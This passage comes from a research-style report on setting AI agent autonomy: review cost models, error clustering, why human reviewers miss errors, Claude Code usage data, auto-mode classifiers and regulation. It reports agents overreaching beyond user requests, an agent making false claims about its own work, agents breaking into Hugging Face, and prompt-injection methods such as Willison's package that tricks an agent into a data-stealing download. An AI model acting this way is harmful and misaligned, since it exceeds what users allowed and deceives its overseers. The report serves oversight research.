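Darapaneni and colleagues describe the low-stakes harm as a third of the review cost, but their answer of 78% fits a harm of 0.3 times the review cost. At exactly one third, the best share is 67%. The difference hardly matters, because costs change little near the best share. In the low-stakes case, even reviewing nothing costs only 2 cents more per action than the best policy. In the medium-stakes case, reviewing everything costs about 1 cent more than the best policy, while reviewing nothing doubles the cost. A company unsure how high the stakes are therefore usually loses less by reviewing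 too much than by reviewing too little.

The model is conceptual, and Darapaneni and colleagues state that nobody has estimated its parameters from data. They suggest that readers start by recording an agent's actions for a week and noting which ones someone reviewed and which did harm. This record could give a rough value for *h*, but measuring *b* would require running the agent at several levels of autonomy, because *b* describes how harm changes with autonomy.

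### What the cost model omits

In the model, a reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only a share *d*, and the missed errors don't spread, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed becomes (c − dh)/(2bh). When *d* is one half, the company in the medium-stakes case should leave 25% of actions unreviewed instead of 8%, because each review prevents less harm for the same money.

The company can also choose not to let the agent take the action. With the half-blind reviewer, even the best policy costs about $1.30 per action. If each action is worth less than that to the company, no level of review makes the agent worth using.

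A single share for all actions is also too crude, since the same agent might send reminders and approve loans. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore suggest setting autonomy separately for each type of action and granting none where the law requires a person to decide. At the 78% level, an agent that takes 10,000 low-stakes actions a day would still need about 2,200 of them reviewed. A company that can't do that many reviews has to hire more reviewers, accept more harm or give the agent less to do.

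They also borrow a rule from computer security research, and suggest that spending on controls shouldn't exceed about 37% of the loss it protects against. The best policy in their own model exceeds this limit in the medium-stakes case, where it spends 92 cents per action on review, or 46% of the $2.00 of harm that would occur without it.

### Checking more after an error

In the cost model, the chance of an error stays constant, but Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* that an agent's errors come in clusters. In one coding session they examined, the agent tried to read a file from the wrong location even though an earlier search had shown the right one. Later it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected code containing it. An agent that relies on its own false claim may make further mistakes.

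The researchers used a Hawkes process, a type of model that seismologists also use for aftershocks. Each error temporarily raises the rate of further errors:

*error rate = baseline rate + boosts from past errors, each of which fades over time*

Suppose an agent normally makes one error every two hours. Each error raises that rate by 1.5 errors an hour, and the increase halves every 20 minutes. Just after an error, the rate is four times the baseline. If an action's expected harm is 30 cents at the baseline rate and a perfect review costs $1, review isn't worthwhile. Just after an error, the expected harm rises to $1.20, so review is worthwhile for about the next seven minutes.

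Yan and colleagues used two sets of records to test whether past errors help predict later ones. One contained 163 sessions from coding agents in five software projects. The researchers fitted the model to some sessions and tested it on 78 others, which contained 52 errors. The other came from a benchmark in which agents face conflicting goals and rules, and it included 270 failures in 9,017 decisions.

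In both cases, the model predicted errors better than a matched model that ignored past errors. For the timing of errors in the coding sessions, it improved the log-likelihood, a standard score for such predictions, by 10.0 (90% interval from 3.0 to 17.6). This is a modest gain, making the likelihood about 21% higher per error.

The analysis was exploratory, and the error labels were provisional. The analysis also doesn't show that one error causes the next, because a difficult stretch of work could produce several unrelated errors. Extra checking after an error makes sense either way, but catching one error will prevent others only if errors cause one another.

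The second half of the study assumes that checking does weaken later errors. In a simulation, software learned when to switch between an autonomous agent and a person working with AI, and it did better than using either arrangement throughout. The best amount of autonomy depended heavily on the assumptions. When the simulation started with the agent in charge, the person was in control 0.9% of the time if errors had half the standard influence on later errors, 46% at the standard influence and 74% at one and a half times the standard. These percentages describe the simulation and aren't targets for a real company.

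### Where to put the approval steps

Clustering concerns when to check. Pal and Bhattacharya, whose rule for handing purchasing steps to a person appeared earlier, also examine where in a process to check and what it costs. In their model, the cost of a case is

*(steps × cost of an agent's step) + (steps handed over × extra cost of a person) + (agent's errors × cost of an error)*

They use entropy to measure how clearly past records favour one next action. Entropy is higher when the next action is harder to predict, and 2 bits is equivalent to four equally likely actions. When they let the agent act alone at up to 2 bits, with limits on rarity and risk, 72% of steps qualified for autonomy, but only 50% of purchases could run from start to finish without a person. With a stricter limit of 1.5 bits, these figures fell to 53% and 7%.

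The drop is so steep because most purchases pass through the same few steps, such as recording an invoice. Pal and Bhattacharya tested on later purchases, where situations between the two limits made up 13% of decisions, but 69% of purchases included at least one. Making an agent reliable at those common steps would save far more human work than improving it at steps that few purchases reach.

They then ran a simple simulated agent on those later purchases. It always chose the most common next action from the earlier records.

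| Entropy limit | Steps handed to a person per purchase | Purchases completed without an agent error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 55.6% |
| 2 bits | 2.26 | 49.6% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 45.2% |

By these figures, if each step handed to a person costs $5 more, moving from the loosest limit to the middle one costs $1.80 per purchase and prevents failure in 4.4% of purchases. That is worthwhile if a failed purchase costs more than about $41. Moving on to the strictest limit is worthwhile only if a failed purchase costs more than about $63.

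The success rates themselves are a poor guide to modern agents. The simulated agent was very basic. Any choice it made that differed from the records counted as an error, even if it would have worked, while every step a person took counted as correct.

How much review an agent needs also depends on how easily a company can tell which cases it will get wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its work, while the other needed them to review 29.6%.

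### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers who rarely see an error may be badly prepared for one. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) traces this concern to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues similarly found that more automation improved people's routine performance but worsened their performance when the automation failed. Good routine performance is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer will catch the errors that matter.

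Reviewers also can't detect some errors from an agent's request alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

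In one experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt that briefly described the action, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests and took a median of 16 seconds per decision. With a display that restated the user's instructions and linked the request to the relevant earlier steps, they approved 24% and took 33 seconds. With a log that listed the same facts in time order, they approved 32.5%, so most of the improvement came simply from giving people the information. The difference between the log and the linked display could be due to chance.

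With time valued at $30 an hour, the better display costs 14 cents more per decision and catches another 31% of unsafe requests. Under the review rule, it is worth using if the expected harm is above about 46 cents. But the volunteers also refused 14% of safe requests with it, instead of 8%. If nearly all requests are safe and each wrong refusal costs $1 to sort out, the threshold rises to about 65 cents.

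People can also approve things they never asked for. Ting Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's request. People who had to decide on every action spent about eight seconds on each and approved 40% of these unrequested ones. Some may have approved them because they welcomed the extra help, not out of carelessness. For example, most approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Without that call, the approval rate is 32%.

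Another group could set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action: allow it, forbid it or have the agent ask. They blocked less of the overreach than the people who decided every time. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. Some later recruits were assigned only to this group, so the comparison wasn't fully randomised.

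Checking finished work is no easier. Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the code contained an error that the supplied tests didn't detect, although the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the error in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who described themselves as advanced programmers did better than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

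Seeing the agent fail made people more careful only briefly, if at all. They caught half the hidden errors in tasks right after an obvious failure, but only 1 in 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that a company shouldn't rely on reviewers' instincts to decide how long extra checking should last after an error.

A clearer display of an agent's work doesn't always help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new way to show what a web-browsing agent had done. The 12 participants found errors faster, but their accuracy barely improved, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. In an earlier round, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

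Fewer, better reviews can catch more errors than many quick ones. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day and gets 10 wrong, and software can flag 20 of the actions as risky, including 8 of the 10 errors. At the rates Hossain and colleagues measured, reviewing all 100 with conventional approval prompts would take 27 minutes and catch 4.5 errors on average. Reviewing only the 20 risky actions with the better display would take 11 minutes and catch about 6.

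Real catch rates could be quite different. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks. Reviewers at work know more about the job and have more to lose, but they may also see hundreds of harmless requests for every harmful one.

### What makes more autonomy defensible

The case for letting an agent act alone is stronger when its mistakes are easy to undo. In the refund example, suppose the shop holds each refund for a day while software compares it with the order. The software finds 90% of wrong refunds, which cost $5 each to cancel. The average cost of an error falls from $200 to $24.50, and the expected harm of a refund falls from $4 to 49 cents, so the employee's $1 review is no longer worthwhile. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission prompts should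 show whether the user can recover from an action, so that people can focus on the actions they can't undo.

Limiting an agent's permissions caps the damage it can do. If the purchasing agent could spend only 10,000 rupees per order and someone checked its prices every day, two bad orders would cost about 3,300 rupees before the company stopped the agent. Yan, Roze and colleagues call permissions and separate environments the first line of defence, and treat human supervision as a way to deal with the remaining risks.

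Under the formula, cheaper human review means reviewing more actions, and so granting less autonomy. An automatic check before every action has the opposite effect, because it reduces the harm from actions that no person reviews. If such a check stopped 80% of the harm in the medium-stakes case, *h* would fall from 80 cents to 16 cents, and the best share of unreviewed actions would rise from 8% to 100%. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where an agent's files come from and blocks forbidden transfers. In tests with one agent, it cut the share of runs with unsafe results from 43% to 5%.

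Riskier actions need more checks. Bhati suggests that a risky software change might need security scans, tests written by people and a limited trial release, while a change to documentation needs far less.

A record of success on similar tasks can also justify more autonomy, but higher stakes require a longer record. In the original refund example, review is worth its cost if more than about 0.7% of refunds are wrong. If an agent makes no errors in *n* independent tasks, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The shop would therefore need about 420 correct refunds in a row before it stopped reviewing them, and more if its reviewers miss some errors. If a wrong payment cost $20,000 instead of $200, it would need about 42,000. The old record could be a poor predictor of performance with a new model or a different kind of refund.

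## How much autonomy users, companies and regulators grant

People who use an agent every day tend to check its work less as its successes add up. Anthropic measured this in its February 2026 study of agents in use, where it also proposed the idea of a deployment overhang.

The study used two sources from late 2025 and early 2026. The first was Claude Code, which records whole sessions, so Anthropic could time each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The second was a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that customers had built on Claude. These calls cover many more kinds of work, but Anthropic couldn't link them into sessions. Its staff couldn't read the underlying data for privacy reasons, so Claude judged how risky each call was and whether a person was involved.

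### From approving to watching

The median turn length in Claude Code was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

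By default, Claude Code asked for approval before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise. Suppose an agent fixing a payment bug wants to run 30 commands. A new user reviews all 30 and rejects the one that would delete the test data. An experienced user lets the commands run, watches the log and stops the agent when it starts editing the wrong file. Watching takes less effort, but it works only if the user notices a problem in time and can undo what the agent has already done.

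However, interruptions are weak evidence that users were watching carefully. In 17% of them, the user stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they had enough help to continue alone. The comparison also doesn't prove that individual users came to trust Claude more. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred fewer approvals from the start.

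A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls made by the customers' agents. That share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones, where approving every step is less practical. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, and 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually test the work before they release it, so the figures could be worse in medicine or finance.

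### Who makes the decisions

The length of a turn doesn't show who makes the decisions, because an agent can spend an hour following a user's detailed plan or choose the whole approach itself in a minute. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude.

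Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. For example, a shop owner might decide that customers need a refund button that rejects orders more than 30 days old, while Claude decides where the code goes and how to write it.

Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average. The average was about 8 when users kept control of execution and about 16 when Claude controlled the planning.

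The model also rated how well users understood the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. A novice's prompt typically led to five actions and an expert's to 12. Much of this gap seems to come from other differences between the sessions. When Anthropic accounted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that comes to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

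Users with more expertise also got better results. Sessions rated novice reached "verified success", which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. Expertise probably explains both the longer runs and the better results, because someone who knows exactly what they want can give an instruction that keeps an agent usefully busy for longer. A novice wouldn't necessarily do better by supervising less. The ratings may also influence each other, because the model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a smooth session can make its user look like an expert.

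The Claude Code figures in both studies cover only interactive sessions, in which a person types the prompts. Anthropic says the non-interactive use it left out of the June study is a substantial share of activity. That use probably includes much of the most autonomous work.

### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concluded in February that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its evidence included the steady growth in the length of the longest turns and data from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also compared its 99.9th-percentile turn, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours.

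As Anthropic acknowledges, those two numbers aren't directly comparable, because METR measures how long the work takes a person, while the 42 minutes is how long Claude ran. If Claude works ten times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn covers seven hours of human work and the gap disappears.

A time horizon is also measured at a 50% success rate, on tasks where failure has no real consequences. Few people would hand over work that matters to a model that fails half the time. If the success curve described earlier has *b* set to 1 and a five-hour horizon, the model has a 90% chance of success only on tasks that take a person no more than 33 minutes, and a 95% chance only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes.

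How long an agent works on its own also depends on what people ask for. A user who wants to know what a function does needs an answer in 20 seconds, and an agent that spent an hour on it wouldn't be making better use of its abilities. To show that people give agents less autonomy than they can handle, researchers would need cases in which people stopped or restricted an agent that would have done fine without them. The data on Anthropic's staff come closest, but the models also improved over those months, so staff may have been giving each model about as much freedom as it could handle.

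Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, because customers who think they are being too cautious will probably use more of its product.

#### What independent data add

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Its timings broadly match Anthropic's. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Much more often they waited for Claude to finish and then objected, responding to about 46% of turns with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed.

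In some sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the code the developer kept. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. The table compares these sessions with the rest.

| Who wrote the code that was kept | Share of sessions | Median AI cost per 100 lines | Possible security flaws added per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person only | 25% | $1.33 | 0.12 |
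| Person and agent | 34% | $0.92 | 0.15 |
| Agent, at least 99% | 41% | $2.71 | 0.47 |

Sessions in which the agent did all the writing had about three times the cost and three times the flaws of sessions in which the work was shared. This comparison is observational, and people may leave the writing to an agent because they couldn't do it themselves. The costs also exclude the developer's own time, which full delegation might save. Users still supervised the agent when it wrote everything, objecting about as often as in other sessions. Still, if agents could handle much more autonomy than they get, the sessions that rely on them most should probably have better results.

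Companies were cautious too, at least in 2025. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people working on 86 agents in use or on trial, and interviewed 20 teams. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most 10 steps before a person intervened. Teams named reliability as their biggest difficulty and deliberately gave up some capability to keep control. A need for speed doesn't explain the limit, since 66% of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond. The sample leans towards the researchers' own contacts, and the 68% may be out of date because models have improved since.

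Zheng and colleagues describe the gap at ExxonMobil as a "deliberate governance choice". Under their framework, a company can start by having an agent act only on instructions. Once the company has a dependable way to undo the agent's changes, it can let the agent work under supervision, and it can tighten the rules again if conditions change. It can do all this without reassessing what the agent is capable of. A gap of this kind is a safety margin, which the company would lose by closing it.

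In healthcare, the gap between what AI systems can do alone and what they are allowed to do may be permanent. According to *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), vendors describe their systems as increasingly agentic, but people interviewed about the systems in use said they work as tightly constrained assistants. If a system will always work under a doctor, a hospital learns little from knowing that it can diagnose, say, 95% of cases correctly on its own.

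*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review of evidence from software engineering and medicine, found that the results of using agents often fell short of what people had expected. Buyers in these cases had overestimated the systems, which is the opposite of what an overhang would suggest.

People give models less freedom than the models can sometimes use successfully, but there is little evidence on whether people would benefit from giving them more.

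The range of things agents can affect has grown. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 publicly available tools for agents. Tools that change something, for instance by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months to February 2026. The rest only read or analyse information. These figures measure what agents can do, not how closely people supervise them.

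### Replacing the approver with software

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would no longer ask the user to approve each action. Instead, a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, checks each one and is meant to block those that are destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps.

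This came weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but Anthropic presents it as a remedy for careless clicking, not as a response to any incident. OpenAI delayed Astra in response to the break-in, but the delay didn't change how much freedom customers give the models they already have.

OpenAI offers something similar in Codex, its coding agent. When Codex asks to do something outside its limits, a second agent can approve or reject the request in place of a person. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the same limits still apply to which files Codex can change and whether it can use the network.

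#### The evidence for auto mode

Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. The approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully users review requests, since most requests are probably harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. The rejected plans show that users are willing to say no when the question seems worth reading. Many users had also stopped answering requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

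The better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers also refused less often as requests accumulated, from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

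The testers were working on an artificial project with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with a conventional prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests, though such requests were far more common there. Real catch rates could be well above 13.6%, but they would have to be far higher to match the classifier.

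Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The people who choose auto mode may use Claude for different work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference. Different work may also partly explain Anthropic's finding that business customers using auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests.

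In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, all 720 such attacks against three Claude models in auto mode failed. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the protection came from the models, and the test can't show much about what auto mode's classifier adds. In a tougher trial by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the classifier still missed 7% of attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it.

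Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval requests don't make people safer, but notes that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running its tests. The download command looks routine, but it runs a program that steals the user's data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

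The new default, auto mode, gives some users' agents more freedom and others less. Users who used to read each request carefully now delegate the decision. Others had told Claude Code to allow any command of a certain type, but auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so the commands they covered are checked again. Users who had already chosen a different default, including one that skips the checks, can keep it.

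#### What an approval means

Software that learns from people's approvals could infer preferences they don't hold. *Let the Agent Do It?*, based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, found that developers were fairly comfortable with limited, low-risk access. They were stricter about sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. But how closely they checked also depended on time pressure and how much they trusted the agent. A developer may keep approving the same command because of fatigue, so the paper advises against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference.

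A refusal can be just as unclear. If a user stops an agent from deleting a file, they may want to keep that file, or they may not want the agent to delete anything. The researchers suggest letting people say which they mean.

When people approve fewer of an agent's steps, it matters more that someone checks the finished work. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 pull requests from agents that larger or better-known projects had accepted in May and early June 2026. GitHub recorded no human reviewer for 44.3% of them. The sample is small, and developers can read code without leaving a formal review, but one would hope to see more recorded reviews if people were shifting their attention from the agent's steps to its results.

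### What the rules require

Rules can set an agent's autonomy by the risk of its use, the type of action it takes, or whether a person can step in. The EU's AI Act combines these approaches. Article 14, on human oversight, will cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include an AI system that a bank uses to assess people's creditworthiness, but not one that books its meeting rooms.

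For high-risk systems, Article 14 mostly requires that people be able to intervene. Those overseeing the bank's system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its decisions and stop it. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, but for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

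Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published on 22 January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data from the start, and to choose significant points at which a person must give approval. The framework focuses more on individual actions than Article 14 does. A bank following it might let an agent collect an applicant's documents by itself but require an employee to approve any rejection.

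*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reports that the framework appeared to be the only formal one specifically for agentic AI, with no equivalent in the EU or the United States. The paper also notes that the framework lacks a generally accepted definition of an agent. The framework states that there is no consensus on a definition and lists common features of agents, such as planning and acting over several steps.

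Safin and Balta offer a more detailed way to set autonomy for each action, meant for public bodies and other regulated organisations. They separate changes that are easy to reverse, such as a draft note on a case, from those that are hard to reverse, such as a payment or a final filing. An agent could write drafts freely, but an official would approve each filing. They also distinguish a checkpoint, where the agent always stops, from an escalation, where it stops only if it judges that it needs help. An auditor can verify that a checkpoint exists, but an escalation depends on the agent noticing its own uncertainty.

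#### Whether people can do what the rules expect

All of these rules rely on a capable overseer, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI wears down the skills that oversight requires. An employee who has watched an agent handle loans for three years may have the authority to override it but may no longer be able to judge when to do so. The paper calls on developers to treat the needs of overseers as seriously as the capabilities of agents, and on organisations to adopt practices that maintain people's skills. It is a position paper, but its argument fits the older research on automation described earlier.

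Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should instead ask whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. The later experiment with testers supports the criticism of approvals. It doesn't show that monitoring works better, since people who stop reading approval requests may also stop reading logs. Anthropic also sells agents, so it has an obvious reason to prefer rules that don't slow them down.

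Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, think there is a more basic problem than attention. Regulators hold a company responsible because they assume that its staff can foresee and control the risks. When an agent chooses its own method, the staff may be unable to do either. Nobody has all the relevant information. The developer knows more about the model's weaknesses but not how the bank will use it, and other firms may have modified the system in between.

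British rules already make named managers answerable for parts of a firm's business. The Mills Review, a 2026 study of AI in retail finance by Britain's financial regulator, warns of a gap between what AI decides and the regulator's ability to find a responsible party, as quoted by Reed and colleagues. It also questions whether the responsible individuals could exercise "meaningful human control".

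Reed and colleagues would keep the company that uses the agent primarily responsible, but extend duties to developers and intermediaries according to what each knows and can prevent. They also argue that regulators can't rely on examining failures afterwards and need to be more active. Microsoft, which sells AI systems, helped fund the research, though the proposal would probably give companies like it more duties.

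When a user approves a harmful command, it is at least clear who made the decision. In auto mode, Anthropic's classifier can let a harmful command through without the user ever seeing the request, and Anthropic decided how the classifier works. Under the approach Reed and colleagues propose, some of the responsibility would move to Anthropic along with the control.
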